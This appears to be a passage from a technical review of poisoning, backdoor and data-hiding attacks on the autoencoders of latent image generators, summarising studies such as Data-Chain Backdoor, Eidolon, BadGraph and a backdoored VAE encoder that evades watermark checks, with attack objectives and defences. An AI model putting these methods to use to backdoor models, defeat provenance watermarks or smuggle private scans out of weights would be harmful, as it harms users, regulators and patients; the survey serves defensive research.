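Stable Diffusion's time steps run from t = 0, where the latent has no noise, to t = 1,000, where it is almost all noise. Near t = 0, the latent contains almost no trace of the noise that the denoiser has to predict, so the denoiser's best guess is zero regardless of the caption. Near t = 1,000, the denoiser can return its input as the prediction. The new word therefore makes little difference to the loss at either end, and textual inversion learns mostly at intermediate steps below about 600.

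Perturbations that target the denoiser's loss follow gradients with the same bias. On 1,000 images, AdvDM raised the loss at low and middle steps but left it unchanged at high ones. PhotoGuard's encoder attack doesn't use the denoiser, yet it also affected training mostly at lower steps. Styborski and colleagues think this happens because the attack changes the clean latent. If the clean latent moves by Δ, the noisy latent moves by α_t Δ, while the noise has strength σ_t. As t rises, α_t falls and σ_t grows, so the poison becomes harder to distinguish from the noise.

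#### Regions of the picture

The poisons spread across the picture because their objectives add up the error at every position, with no extra weight on the object. The perturbation budget applies to each pixel separately, so leaving the background alone wouldn't allow a larger change to the object. When the researchers tracked the loss during training on clean photographs, it fell much more inside the object's outline than outside. With poisoned photographs, it fell by the same proportion in both regions, so training was fitting the word to the background as much as to the object.

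#### A defence in three parts

The researchers used these findings to design a defence for people who train on poisoned pictures. It compresses each picture as a JPEG at a quality setting of 25, trains only at steps from 500 upwards, and counts the loss only on and just around the object. With M as a mask that is 1 in that region and 0 elsewhere, the loss becomes

L = 𝔼[ ‖M ⊙ (ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(y)))‖² ], with z = E(JPEG(x)) and t ≥ 500,

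where ⊙ means multiplying position by position. The mask applies to the loss and not the picture, so the denoiser can still use the background as context.

They tested the defence on CustomConcept101, a public collection of pictures for testing personalisation. The scores below, computed with the vision network DINOv2, measure how similar the generated pictures are to the clean originals. Higher scores are better. The high-noise columns use steps from 600 upwards.

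| Training pictures | No defence | JPEG | High noise | Mask | JPEG and high noise | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| AdvDM | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Average of six poisons | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

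With all three parts, training on poisoned pictures worked as well on average as ordinary training on clean ones. Three existing methods for cleaning the pictures averaged only 0.19 to 0.26. Stopping training early doesn't avoid the poison's effect either. On a smaller collection, training on pictures with the encoder attack scored 0.09 after both 1,000 and 10,000 steps, while the score for clean pictures rose from 0.36 to 0.44.

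Used alone, restricting training to high noise raised the score against the encoder attack only from 0.10 to 0.12. It avoids the steps where AdvDM raises the loss most, but the encoder attack puts the wrong content into the latent itself, and added noise weakens that content without correcting it. JPEG compression works better because it changes the picture before it reaches the encoder. Without compression, the latents of poisoned pictures had too much or too little fine detail, depending on the poison. Compression brought them closer to those of clean pictures.

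All six poisons are older methods that were not designed to survive this defence. Someone who knew about it could include JPEG compression in the search for a perturbation and concentrate on the remaining noise levels. The results also concern objects, which have a background to mask out. An artist's style usually covers the whole picture, so the mask would probably help less against someone protecting a style.

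### When compression removes a trigger

The encoder can also weaken poison. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…*, suggest that latent compression is one reason ordinary image-to-image models can remove protective perturbations. This weakening matters more for an attacker who needs a pattern to reappear in generated pictures.

People increasingly use diffusion models to make training pictures for image classifiers. An attacker could exploit this by publishing a diffusion model that adds a faint pattern, the trigger, to every picture it makes of a golf ball. A classifier trained on these pictures would associate the trigger with golf balls. The attacker could then add the trigger to a picture of something else to make the classifier label it a golf ball. This is a clean-label attack, in which every training picture has the correct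 label, so checking labels doesn't reveal it.

To plant the trigger p, the attacker adds it to golf-ball photographs and trains the diffusion model on them. In a latent model, the trigger has to survive compression, so at the very least

D(E(x + p)) − D(E(x)) ≈ p.

Nightshade doesn't have to meet this condition because it only has to change the latent. None of its perturbation has to reappear in the output.

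#### The Data-Chain Backdoor study

In *Data-Chain Backdoor* (December 2025), Lu, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on pictures of golf balls carrying a trigger called COMBAT, a fine pattern that a neural network tailors to each picture. They then trained a classifier on equal numbers of real and generated pictures. It classified only 2.5% of triggered test pictures as golf balls (the attack success rate).

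They give three reasons. The pretrained model does not easily learn new fine patterns, the autoencoder blurs them, and the denoiser tends to remove them as if they were noise. To get around this, they designed the trigger to keep working after blurring, which they used as a quick substitute for the autoencoder, and averaged the tailored patterns into a single one for the whole class. They also changed the fine-tuning objective to keep the trigger out of other classes and to make the model treat triggered and clean pictures differently.

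With all these changes, the success rate rose to 46.5%. Changing only the fine-tuning objective, with the original trigger and the same autoencoder, had raised it to 26.4%, so compression can't account for the whole failure. The new trigger added the other 20.1 percentage points, but this gain doesn't isolate the encoder's effect, because a single pattern is easier to learn than one that changes with every picture, and resistance to blurring also helps against the denoiser. Without the part of the objective that protects other classes, success fell to 0.2%, because the trigger appeared in their pictures too and no longer marked golf balls.

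The final figure also depends on a stronger trigger at test time. The researchers trained the diffusion model with a COMBAT strength of 10 on the 0–255 scale but tested the classifier with a strength of 25, which they describe as still faint. The trigger that fooled the classifier was therefore two and a half times as strong as the one that had passed through the encoder.

#### The same loss without an encoder

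In another experiment, they trained a diffusion model from scratch on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. This model works directly on pixels, so it has no encoder, which makes it a useful comparison. The table compares the success rates of classifiers trained on poisoned photographs with those of classifiers trained partly on the diffusion model's pictures.

| Trigger | Poisoned photographs | Generated pictures |
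|---|---|---|
| Stripes (SIG) | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| Simple fixed pattern (LC) | 67.3% | 72.2% |
| COMBAT | 97.7% | 75.0% |
| Narcissus | 98.8% | 63.3% |

The two simple triggers remained as effective as before, but COMBAT and Narcissus, which rely on finer details, became much less effective. A diffusion model can therefore blur a fine trigger even without an encoder.

The encoder may weaken the triggers further. In a latent model trained from scratch on larger pictures, the blur-resistant version of COMBAT fell from 74.5% to 51.6%, compared with 97.7% to 79.8% in the pixel model. The stripes fell from 75.6% to 66.8%, though they had lost nothing in the pixel model. But the photographs, resolution and classifier also changed between the two experiments, so we can't attribute the larger drops to the encoder. A controlled test would train two otherwise similar models on the same triggered pictures,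 one with an autoencoder and one without.

Stripes may survive more easily because they are wider than fine patterns. The SIG trigger has six waves across the picture. In a picture 256 pixels wide, each wave covers about 43 pixels, or more than five positions in a latent with a downsampling factor of 8, so the latent can record the variation from one position to the next. A pattern that changes every two or three pixels has to fit inside a single position, where the same few channels also have to hold the rest of the picture's detail.

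### Triggers designed to survive the autoencoder

*Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* (Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues, 2026), presented at the computer vision conference CVPR, describes Eidolon, an attack that takes the autoencoder into account from the start. The attacker again supplies an infected diffusion model, but this one adds the trigger, a small patterned patch, only when a prompt contains certain words, such as a common misspelling of "cat". The model then draws a dog with the patch on it, and the user, who asked for a cat, labels the picture "cat". A classifier trained on such pictures learns to associate the patch with cats.

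Unlike the golf balls, these pictures have the wrong label, so the user might catch them by running an image recognition model over the collection. Al Nahian and colleagues therefore designed the patch to make such a model classify the pictures as cats. They included the autoencoder in the search so that the patch would still have this effect after compression and reconstruction. They fine-tuned the denoiser and the text encoder but kept the image encoder's weights fixed.

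Eidolon was compared with a fixed patch and with one designed without the autoencoder. BLIP, a vision-language model, first checked the labels of 180 triggered pictures of each kind. A classifier was then trained on the pictures that passed.

| Patch | Passed the label check | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.50% | 3.36% |
| Designed without the autoencoder | 0.60% | 3.50% |
| Designed with the autoencoder | 97.22% | 99.76% |

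Much of the difference between 3.50% and 99.76% comes from the label check, so it is not strong evidence that the autoencoder destroys ordinary triggers. The study normally put the trigger in 500 of 10,000 generated pictures (5%). If 0.60% of those pass the check, three remain in the training set, compared with about 486 for Eidolon. In another test, Eidolon needed about 50 triggered pictures to reach a success rate of 50%, so three would probably achieve little even if the autoencoder preserved the patch perfectly.

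The label check is better evidence about the autoencoder. A patch designed to fool an image recognition model no longer fooled it unless the attacker had included the autoencoder in the design. The patch may still have been clearly visible, since compression can ruin its misleading details but leave its general appearance intact. To find out how well each patch survives as a trigger, the researchers would have to train classifiers on equal numbers of unfiltered pictures with each patch.

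The patch also looked much the same in example pictures generated with three other versions of the autoencoder, though this tests only the decoder. The attack had a success rate of 91.3% on Stable Diffusion 3, which has a newer autoencoder, for one pair of classes, birds and cats, so it isn't limited to the older autoencoder.

### A different explanation for weak triggers

Pixel triggers can also fail on generated pictures for a reason unrelated to compression. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, added COMBAT-style triggers to pictures after a diffusion model had generated them, so the triggers never passed through an encoder. The triggers were still much less effective than on real photographs.

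Xiang and colleagues think the classifier can recognise the object too easily. A clean-label trigger works best when it makes the object harder to recognise, because a classifier in training then has to rely on the trigger. After adding the trigger, they measured a clean classifier's confidence in the correct label. On a set of ImageNet pictures, its average confidence was 0.33 for real photographs and 0.45 for generated ones. But on pictures of pets, the figures were 0.29 and 0.30, a difference that seems too small to explain much.

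Their solution was to place the trigger in the latent. Partway through generation, the attacker rescales and shifts the noisy latent, and the remaining denoising steps make the change less visible. Placing the trigger there raised the success rate by 46.43% on average. The encoder can't filter out the trigger because the attacker adds it after encoding. But the attacker needs control over the generation process, which someone who only contributes training images doesn't have.

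### Which poisons benefit from the encoder

Some finely detailed perturbations get through the encoder and others don't. PhotoGuard's are faint but have a large effect on the latent, while COMBAT's pattern largely disappears. PhotoGuard follows the encoder's gradient to find the pixel changes that move the latent most. COMBAT was designed to influence a classifier, and the encoder may discard the changes that do this. JPEG compression weakens PhotoGuard's perturbations for a similar reason, since they weren't designed with JPEG in mind.

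The encoder therefore helps poisons that work just by giving the denoiser a misleading latent, such as Nightshade and PhotoGuard's encoder attack, but hinders those that depend on a fine pixel pattern reappearing in the output. Attackers can get around this by using a coarser pattern or by using the autoencoder to design the pattern. The filtering is a side effect of compression and may weaken as autoencoders improve. The FLUX autoencoders reconstruct images more exactly, so they should preserve finer triggers. Representation autoencoders might remove more of them, but the published trigger experiments don't cover either family. If the autoencoder is public, an attacker can test how much of a trigger survives before poisoning any data, by encoding and decoding an image that contains it.

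## Can the encoder itself carry a backdoor?

The attacks on images and training data all leave the encoder unchanged and look for images that exploit it. An attacker who can alter the encoder's weights has an easier job, because they can choose how it will react. In August 2026, researchers planted backdoors in the encoders of Stable Diffusion and FLUX, but used them only to defeat watermark checks. Evidence about other uses comes from related systems, such as image compressors and molecule generators.

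### What the attacker trains the encoder to do

The attacker starts with a working encoder E and trains an altered copy, E′, to minimise

L = 𝔼[ ‖E′(x) − E(x)‖² + λ‖E′(x + p) − z_target‖² ].

The first term keeps the latents of ordinary pictures unchanged, so the rest of the model works as usual. The second maps any picture containing the trigger p to a latent the attacker chooses. This latent can be the same for every picture or depend on x. The constant λ balances the two terms. Since x and x + p may look identical to a person, the altered encoder must become extremely sensitive to one particular pattern without changing its response to anything else.

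PhotoGuard and similar attacks need a new search for each picture. With a backdoor, the attacker does the work once, during training, and anyone who knows the trigger can then add it to a picture instantly.

Poisoned training data is a poor way to plant a backdoor in an autoencoder. The autoencoder's correct output is its input, as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out for compression models in *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression*. Adding triggered pictures to the training set would just teach it to reproduce the trigger. The attacker therefore needs control of the training objective or the finished weights.

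### When a backdoored encoder would matter

Text-to-image generation doesn't run the image encoder, so a prompt can't trigger a backdoor in it. The backdoor can only take effect while developers are training the generator, or when someone gives the finished system an image.

The backdoor affects training only if some of the training pictures carry the trigger. Otherwise, the altered encoder produces almost the same latents as the original, and the denoiser learns almost the same thing. An attacker who can also contribute pictures could add the trigger to correctly captioned photographs of cars, which the encoder would then encode as cows. This would have the same effect as Nightshade, but without a separate search for each photograph. If the developers then released the model with only the decoder, nobody inspecting the release would find the encoder that caused the problem.

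The other route exists in any system that edits pictures, makes variations of them or turns them into video. In *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) made an editing model produce a preset result when the input picture carries an invisible watermark. They planted this backdoor by poisoning the training data, not by altering an encoder. *Backdoor in Seconds* (2024) describes a Stable Diffusion model for image variations that generates cats whenever the input picture carries a trigger. A trigger in an input picture can therefore control what a complete system generates, but these results don't show that altering the autoencoder's encoder would be enough.

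An attacker might target the decoder instead of the encoder because the decoder runs every time. But in text-to-image generation, the decoder's input comes from the denoiser, so the attacker would have to get the denoiser to put a recognisable signal in the latent to make the decoder react to particular prompts.

### Backdoors in ordinary autoencoders

In *BAAAN*, Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) describe their attack as the first backdoor in an autoencoder. They trained autoencoders on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and celebrity faces. In some training batches, they added a coloured square to one corner of each picture and trained the autoencoder to output either one fixed image or a colour negative of the input.

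On the faces, the altered autoencoder rebuilt clean pictures with a mean squared error of 0.0031, only 0.0004 more than a clean autoencoder's. When the square was present, it produced the negative with an error of 0.0036. It reproduced the fixed image almost perfectly.

The square covered about 2.4% of each face picture and was plainly visible. Salem and colleagues also trained both halves of the autoencoder together, so we can't tell which half held the backdoor. The encoder may have recorded the square as a normal encoder would, and only the decoder may have learned to react to it. In a latent diffusion model, an attacker who replaces only the encoder can't rely on a backdoored decoder.

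### Compression models with an altered encoder

Yu and colleagues did attack the encoder separately from the decoder. They targeted neural networks that replace image formats such as JPEG. These networks have an encoder, a decoder, and a module that rounds the latent and packs it into a file. The team retrained only the encoder, using public pictures, and left everything else unchanged.

A second network made a slightly different trigger for each picture by adjusting some of the picture's spatial frequencies. The typical change was about 1.3 on the 0–255 scale. On one model, the trigger increased file size about 36 times, from 0.26 bits per pixel to 9.45.

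This was then compared with altering only the decoder. The goal of the segmentation test was to make another network label cars as road. The goal of the face test was to stop a recognition network from matching two pictures of the same person, which had a similarity score of 0.73 without a trigger.

| Aim of the attack | Encoder altered | Decoder altered |
|---|---|---|
| Larger files (bits per pixel, higher is worse) | 11.18 | not possible |
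| Ruined pictures (PSNR, lower is worse) | 6.18 | 8.53 |
| Cars labelled as road (success rate) | 94.6% | 61.2% |
| Faces not recognised (similarity, lower is worse) | 0.407 | 0.674 |

The decoder can't affect file size because it runs after the file has been created. For the other aims, Yu and colleagues suggest that the unaltered encoder weakens the trigger before it reaches the decoder. They didn't test this explanation, for example by measuring how much of the trigger remained in the latent, but it fits the Data-Chain Backdoor experiments, in which fine patterns largely failed to survive a latent diffusion model. A backdoored decoder can still do harm, since a PSNR of 8.53 means the picture is ruined.

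One of the compression models uses diffusion, which makes it more like an image generator. With only its encoder altered, it reconstructed triggered images with a PSNR of about 5. This model was easy to attack, though, since a white square in the corner worked nearly as well as the tailored trigger.

Retraining the altered encoders on 5,000 clean pictures didn't remove the backdoor. Compressing the input with JPEG worked better. On another model, JPEG at a quality setting of 50 cut triggered files from 6.21 bits per pixel to 0.80. Yu and colleagues then trained a version to withstand such processing, and its files still took 2.53 bits per pixel after the same compression.

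### Which training stage matters in BadGraph

*BadGraph* (Ye, Chen and Dai, 2025) attacked a complete latent diffusion model, 3M-Diffusion, which designs molecules from written descriptions. The attack added the word "[THIIRANE]" to the start of some descriptions in the training data and attached a small sulphur-containing ring, which can be toxic, to the matching molecules. The aim was to make the trained model add the ring whenever a prompt contained the word.

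3M-Diffusion is trained in three stages. The first aligns a text encoder with a molecule encoder, so that a molecule and its description get similar representations. The second trains the molecule encoder and decoder as a VAE, and the third trains the diffusion model on the VAE's latents. Ye and colleagues poisoned 34% of the data in different stages.

| Stages with poisoned data | Attack success rate |
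|---|---|
| Alignment only | 0% |
| VAE and diffusion | 82% |
| All three | 82% |

Poisoning the last two stages is therefore enough, and poisoning the first as well adds nothing. According to Ye and colleagues, the diffusion model has to learn which latent goes with the trigger word, and the decoder has to learn to turn that latent into a molecule with the ring. The alignment stage doesn't directly determine what the model generates.

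They never poisoned the VAE and the diffusion model separately, so the experiment doesn't show that both have to be poisoned. The diffusion model probably matters more. By their account, the diffusion stage connects the trigger word to a latent, while the VAE stage teaches the decoder to rebuild molecules. Poisoned molecules in the VAE's training data would then mainly help the decoder learn to rebuild a rare ring. If the attacker chose a common structure that the decoder already rebuilt well, poisoning the diffusion stage alone might work.

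According to the text, the last two stages of this experiment used the ChEBI-20 dataset, but the figures for the clean model and the 82% attack are identical to those from the main experiment on another dataset, PubChem. The main experiment on ChEBI-20 gave 80.1%, so the conclusion would be much the same with either dataset.

BadGraph shows that a backdoor can run through a latent diffusion model from prompt to output, but not that the encoder can hide one. The trigger is in the text, and the poisoned VAE simply learns to reconstruct the molecules in its training data.

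### Backdoors in the encoders used for image recognition

Backdoor attacks on self-supervised encoders, which learn visual features without labels, are well established. BadEncoder, for example, retrains an encoder so that any picture containing the attacker's trigger gets features close to those of a chosen class. A classifier built on those features then assigns such pictures to that class, even if its developer trained it on clean data.

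In *DEFUSE*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) reproduced seven such attacks on CLIP, which was trained on images with captions, and on a smaller network trained on images alone. The three attacks that manipulated the training directly succeeded 84%, 89% and nearly 100% of the time. The four that only poisoned the training data succeeded between 51% and 95% of the time. These encoders can therefore pick up a backdoor from their training data, unlike the autoencoders in compression models. According to earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite, poisoning as little as 0.001% of the data can be enough.

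Representation autoencoders and some tokenizers use frozen encoders of this general kind. *Vision Foundation Models as Effective Visual Tokenizers for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) describes a tokenizer built on frozen vision models. Training a generator on this tokenizer wouldn't remove a backdoor in the vision model, because the vision model's weights stay frozen.

It is less certain that the backdoor would have much effect there. The attacks are designed to fool classifiers, which typically use a single list of numbers for the whole picture, whereas a representation autoencoder uses separate features for each patch. In a picture of a dog, a trigger might move the whole-picture numbers towards "banana" while the features for most patches still describe a dog.

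DEFUSE fine-tunes Stable Diffusion XL to draw pictures from the features of a suspect encoder. When the input picture carries a trigger, the result tends to be either the attacker's target or something meaningless. This suggests that a generator trained on a backdoored encoder's features can reproduce the backdoor's effect. But in DEFUSE those features replace the prompt, and the model still works on its own autoencoder's latents. Finding out how serious the problem is would require repeating the experiment on a representation autoencoder, with an attack aimed at the patch features.

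### Text encoders are a separate problem

Most research on backdoors in text-to-image models has focused on components other than the image encoder. The survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) lists the denoiser, the text encoder and personalisation methods as the main places to hide a backdoor, but not the autoencoder. *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) altered only Stable Diffusion's text encoder, so that replacing a Latin "o" in the prompt with the identical-looking Cyrillic one could make the model follow a different, hidden prompt. *Trigger without Trace* (2025) uses a particular sentence structure as the trigger. These backdoors change what the model is asked to draw but don't affect how it encodes images. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) found that such backdoors also degrade the results for concepts related to the target, even without the trigger,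 and proposes measuring this effect to detect tampering. This test wouldn't detect an altered image encoder, because the text encoder would be clean.

### A backdoor in Stable Diffusion and FLUX encoders

Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) showed directly that an encoder can carry a backdoor in *Robust Watermarks Meet Backdoored Models*. They altered the VAE encoders of Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1-dev and left the decoders and denoisers unchanged. They didn't test a video model.

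The aim was to defeat semantic watermarks, which hide a pattern in the random noise from which a picture is generated. To check for the watermark, a verifier encodes the picture, runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the starting noise, and looks for the pattern. This check is one of the few tasks in text-to-image generation that needs the encoder.

In Liu and colleagues' scenario, a company supplies an image generator with a watermark, as regulators require, but gives the verifier a backdoored encoder. The company then passes the trigger to favoured users, who add it to their pictures. For a picture with the trigger, the encoder's target output is −E(x), the picture's normal latent with every sign reversed. Two of the three watermarks they tested store the message in the signs of the starting noise, so reversing the signs scrambles it. The reversal also leaves the overall spread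 of latent values looking normal.

The table shows the percentage of watermarked pictures that the check recognised, and the percentage that escaped it once they carried the trigger.

| Model | Watermark | Recognised, original encoder | Recognised, altered encoder | Escaped with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Tree-Ring | 96.8 | 93.5 | 88.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Gaussian Shading | 95.9 | 98.7 | 86.0 |
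| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | PRCMark | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Tree-Ring | 98.1 | 90.1 | 97.1 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Gaussian Shading | 98.6 | 87.0 | 93.8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | PRCMark | 94.0 | 86.4 | 99.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Tree-Ring | 94.5 | 94.0 | 99.1 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Gaussian Shading | 99.8 | 100.0 | 92.5 |
| FLUX.1-dev | PRCMark | 99.7 | 99.6 | 96.0 |

The backdoor works on all three autoencoders, including FLUX's newer one, where it is best hidden. On Stable Diffusion XL, the altered encoder misses 13% of Gaussian Shading marks that carry no trigger, compared with 1.4% for the original. An auditor who knew the normal rate could notice the difference.

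Another test measured how much the altered weights contribute. The trigger hid the PRCMark watermark from the original encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 only 3.6% of the time with a budget of 2 on the 0–255 scale, and 31.6% of the time with a budget of 8. Against the altered encoder, it succeeded every time with either budget. Adding the trigger takes a fraction of a millisecond, whereas the best of three existing methods for removing watermarks took almost three minutes per picture and succeeded 97% of the time.

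#### What happens with a different encoder

Liu and colleagues also had the verifier check Stable Diffusion 2.1 pictures with a different public autoencoder. The trigger then worked only 30% to 35% of the time. After they redesigned it to transfer better, it worked 55% to 62% of the time. They conclude that changing the encoder weakens the attack but doesn't eliminate it.

That conclusion probably needs correcting. The two autoencoders used in the swap are fine-tuned versions of the original Stable Diffusion autoencoder, and according to the developers' model card, the fine-tuning changed only the decoder. If so, the verifier went back to using the clean encoder. The results are consistent with this, since the success rate for PRCMark after the swap was 31.6%, the same as for that trigger on the unaltered encoder.

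On this reading, the swap removed the backdoor completely and left only an ordinary adversarial perturbation that works on many pictures. That is still a concern, because a single fixed pattern hid more than half of the watermarks from an encoder nobody had tampered with. But we can't tell from this test whether the trigger would work on an independently trained encoder.

#### What the demonstration leaves open

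Liu and colleagues didn't train a generator on an altered encoder or use one to edit pictures. An altered encoder seems likely to affect editing, because the denoiser would start from a latent with all its signs reversed, which probably looks nothing like the user's picture. An attacker who wanted to control the result instead of spoiling it would have to make the encoder output the latent of a chosen picture instead of −E(x). This is plausible, because the compression experiments suggest that an altered encoder can produce quite specific effects. The effect on training is harder to predict, because it also depends on how many triggered pictures reach the training set and on their captions.

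### Detecting a triggered picture

Decoding each picture's latent exposes disguised training images, and it should also reveal many triggered pictures. Liu and colleagues tested 17 defences against their backdoor, but not this one. They compared reconstructions only for pictures without the trigger, whose average PSNR fell from 35.03 to 34.98. Their attack reverses the latent's signs, which should make the decoded picture visibly wrong, so this check would probably catch it. The check would be less useful against a backdoor that changed the latent only slightly.

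Encoders made for image recognition have no decoder, so the defender has to build one. An earlier method, DeDe, trains a decoder to rebuild the picture from its features and measures the error pixel by pixel. DEFUSE instead uses the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL as the decoder and checks only whether the new picture shows the same kind of thing as the original, by comparing their DINOv2 features.

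Chen and colleagues measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which in their tests is about 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. DEFUSE scored between 0.81 and 0.96 on the seven attacks, and DeDe scored between 0.46 and 0.73. DeDe was designed for 64 × 64 images, and its reconstructions were much worse at the 224 × 224 size used in these tests.

These scores come from test sets in which about half the pictures carried a trigger, which would be very unusual in practice. Against BadEncoder, DEFUSE caught 93.4% of triggered pictures, and 84.3% of the pictures it flagged were triggered, which implies that it also flagged about 17% of clean pictures. At those rates, if only 1% of pictures carried a trigger, about one in 20 flagged pictures would have one. When Chen and colleagues tested defences on a training set with 1% triggered pictures, nearly all of them failed.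 DEFUSE filtered out one of the attacks well enough to cut its success rate to 10% or less.

Another attack targeted the DEFUSE detector by adding a second perturbation, with a budget of 16, to make the redrawn picture resemble the original. This lowered the detector's AUC to 0.78, but adding random noise to the pictures raised it to 0.90.

All these methods examine images, so they can detect a backdoor only when someone uses it. A developer who tests a new encoder on clean images will see nothing wrong. DEFUSE also relies on DINOv2 as a trusted reference, which doesn't work if the suspect encoder is DINOv2 itself, the default choice for representation autoencoders. The defender would then need a different reference model and some reason to trust it.

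### Inspecting the weights

A defender can inspect an encoder's weights for a backdoor without waiting for a trigger, but this did badly against Liu and colleagues' attack, which trained the altered encoder to keep its weights statistically similar to the original's. A classifier built to detect tampered networks labelled all 20 backdoored encoders clean. Pruning, which deletes parts of the network that seem unimportant, damaged the watermark check before it removed the backdoor. Further training on 8,000 clean pictures left most of the backdoor in place.

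Some of these methods were adapted from image classifiers, so better ones may be possible. If the encoder is supposed to be a copy of a public one, the defender can instead compare its weights directly with the official ones. This should work even for many modified autoencoders, since versions that retrain only the decoder should keep the original encoder unchanged.

### File formats and checksums

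Some protections cover the model file but not the network stored in it. Older model files can contain code that runs when someone opens them, and attackers have used this on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The SafeTensors format prevents this by storing only numbers. However, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that the format does not prevent malicious behaviour in the model. A backdoored encoder consists of ordinary numbers, so a SafeTensors file can store it.

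A checksum, or hash, is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file is altered. Liu and colleagues recommend hashes to stop someone from secretly replacing an encoder after an audit. This works if the defender has the hash of a version they trust, though harmless conversions to lower numerical precision also change the hash, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. Hashes can't help if the publisher planted the backdoor in the official file, as in Liu and colleagues' own scenario. For that case, they suggest having trusted third parties train the autoencoder or having regulators oversee its training.

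Even a matching hash covers only the checked file. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) attacks the software that supplies a diffusion model's random numbers and leaves the weights bit-for-bit identical to the official release. Unlike a backdoor in the encoder, this attack can affect text-to-image generation directly. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) hides the malicious behaviour in the code that defines the network's structure. Some popular tools download and run this code together with the weights. To rule out both attacks, developers would have to check the program code and the libraries it depends on as carefully as the encoder's weights.

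## Can private data be hidden in, or leak from, the encoder's weights?

Someone could deliberately hide private pictures in an encoder's weights, or ordinary training could leave traces of the pictures it used. Unlike a backdoor, hidden data doesn't have to change what the encoder does. Researchers demonstrated deliberate hiding in 2026, but not in the autoencoder of an image generator. The evidence on accidental leakage comes mostly from small autoencoders and denoisers.

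### Patient scans in an exported model

Some medical platforms let researchers train models on patient scans but not copy the scans. The platforms let researchers export the trained model, assuming it contains only parameters. Thellier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement*, showed that a dishonest researcher could use the model to smuggle scans out. Their attack uses a separate autoencoder, trained on other scans of the same kind, to compress each image into 512 numbers. The attacker stores these numbers among the model's weights and decodes them after export.

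The images were hidden in ordinary 30-megabyte medical networks, each with about eight million weights. Hiding 1,641 images used about 10% of the weights. The table shows how this affected each network's performance on its own task and how closely the recovered images matched the originals. Dice measures how well a predicted outline overlaps the true one, and 100 is a perfect score.

| Task of the model | Score, nothing hidden | Score, images hidden | SSIM of recovered images |
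|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining brain tumours (Dice) | 77.0 | 73.9 | 0.83 |
| Outlining liver tumours (Dice) | 81.5 | 81.0 | 0.53 |
| Classifying chest X-rays (AUC, %) | 75.9 | 73.6 | 0.64 |

Thellier and colleagues stored 99 MRI volumes of 153 slices each in nearly all of the brain model's weights, and the model still outlined tumours about as well as before. The recovered scans are approximate but anatomically recognisable. The team didn't test whether anyone could identify a patient from them.

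A platform can alter a model's weights before release to try to destroy any data hidden in them. Fine-tuning lowered the SSIM of the recovered brain scans from 0.83 to 0.68. Deleting 40% of the weights or rounding them to 4 bits also degraded the images gradually. An older method that stores images as exact bits recovered brain scans with an SSIM of 0.95, but it could hide only 67 scans and failed after the same changes.

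### Compromised training tools

Private data can also leak when the person training the model is honest but uses tampered software. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker publishes an open-source training tool that copies some of the user's training images into the model. If the user later shares the model, the attacker downloads it and extracts the images, without needing access to the user's computer.

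Kim and colleagues hid 100 images of 64 × 64 pixels in image classifiers, with a setting that had room for about 146. The recovered images were practically identical to the originals, with an SSIM of 1.000. The classifiers' accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point, but by more than 7 points when their last layers were deep and narrow. The images remained recognisable after 8-bit rounding, deletion of 30% of the weights, and further training, but the evidence for this is example pictures rather than scores.

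They also gave the tool to 30 final-year software students with little knowledge of deep learning. Only one found the malicious code, with the help of an AI code reviewer. The paper's figures for this study are not fully consistent, but they all imply that almost everyone missed the code. Tampered software can leak other secrets too. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used it to hide a model's training settings in its released weights.

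### How much could an encoder hold?

None of these experiments hid data in the autoencoder of a latent generator, but a rough calculation gives an idea of its capacity. Kim and colleagues use at most 60% of a layer for hidden data, to leave enough weights for the model's own task. Stable Diffusion's encoder has several layers with 512 input channels, 512 output channels and 3 × 3 filters. Such a layer has

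512 × 512 × 3 × 3 = 2,359,296 weights,

and 60% of that is about 1,415,578. A Stable Diffusion latent for a 512 × 512 picture has 16,384 numbers, so the layer could hold

1,415,578 / 16,384 ≈ 86 latents.

Without compression, each image would need 786,432 numbers, so the layer could hold only one. The autoencoder therefore lets an attacker hide many more images in the same space, and its public decoder can turn the latents back into images. At 512 numbers per image, as in the medical attack, the same layer could hold about 2,760 images, though at lower quality and only of the kind the attacker's autoencoder was trained on.

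The estimate probably overstates how much an attacker could hide. The 60% limit comes from the final layers of classifiers, which tend to have spare weights. An autoencoder has to reproduce fine detail, and may fail to do so if hidden data takes up more than half of a layer. An attacker also couldn't hide much in a supposed copy of a public encoder, because comparing it with the official weights would reveal the changes. The attack is more plausible with a new autoencoder that someone trains on private pictures and then publishes.

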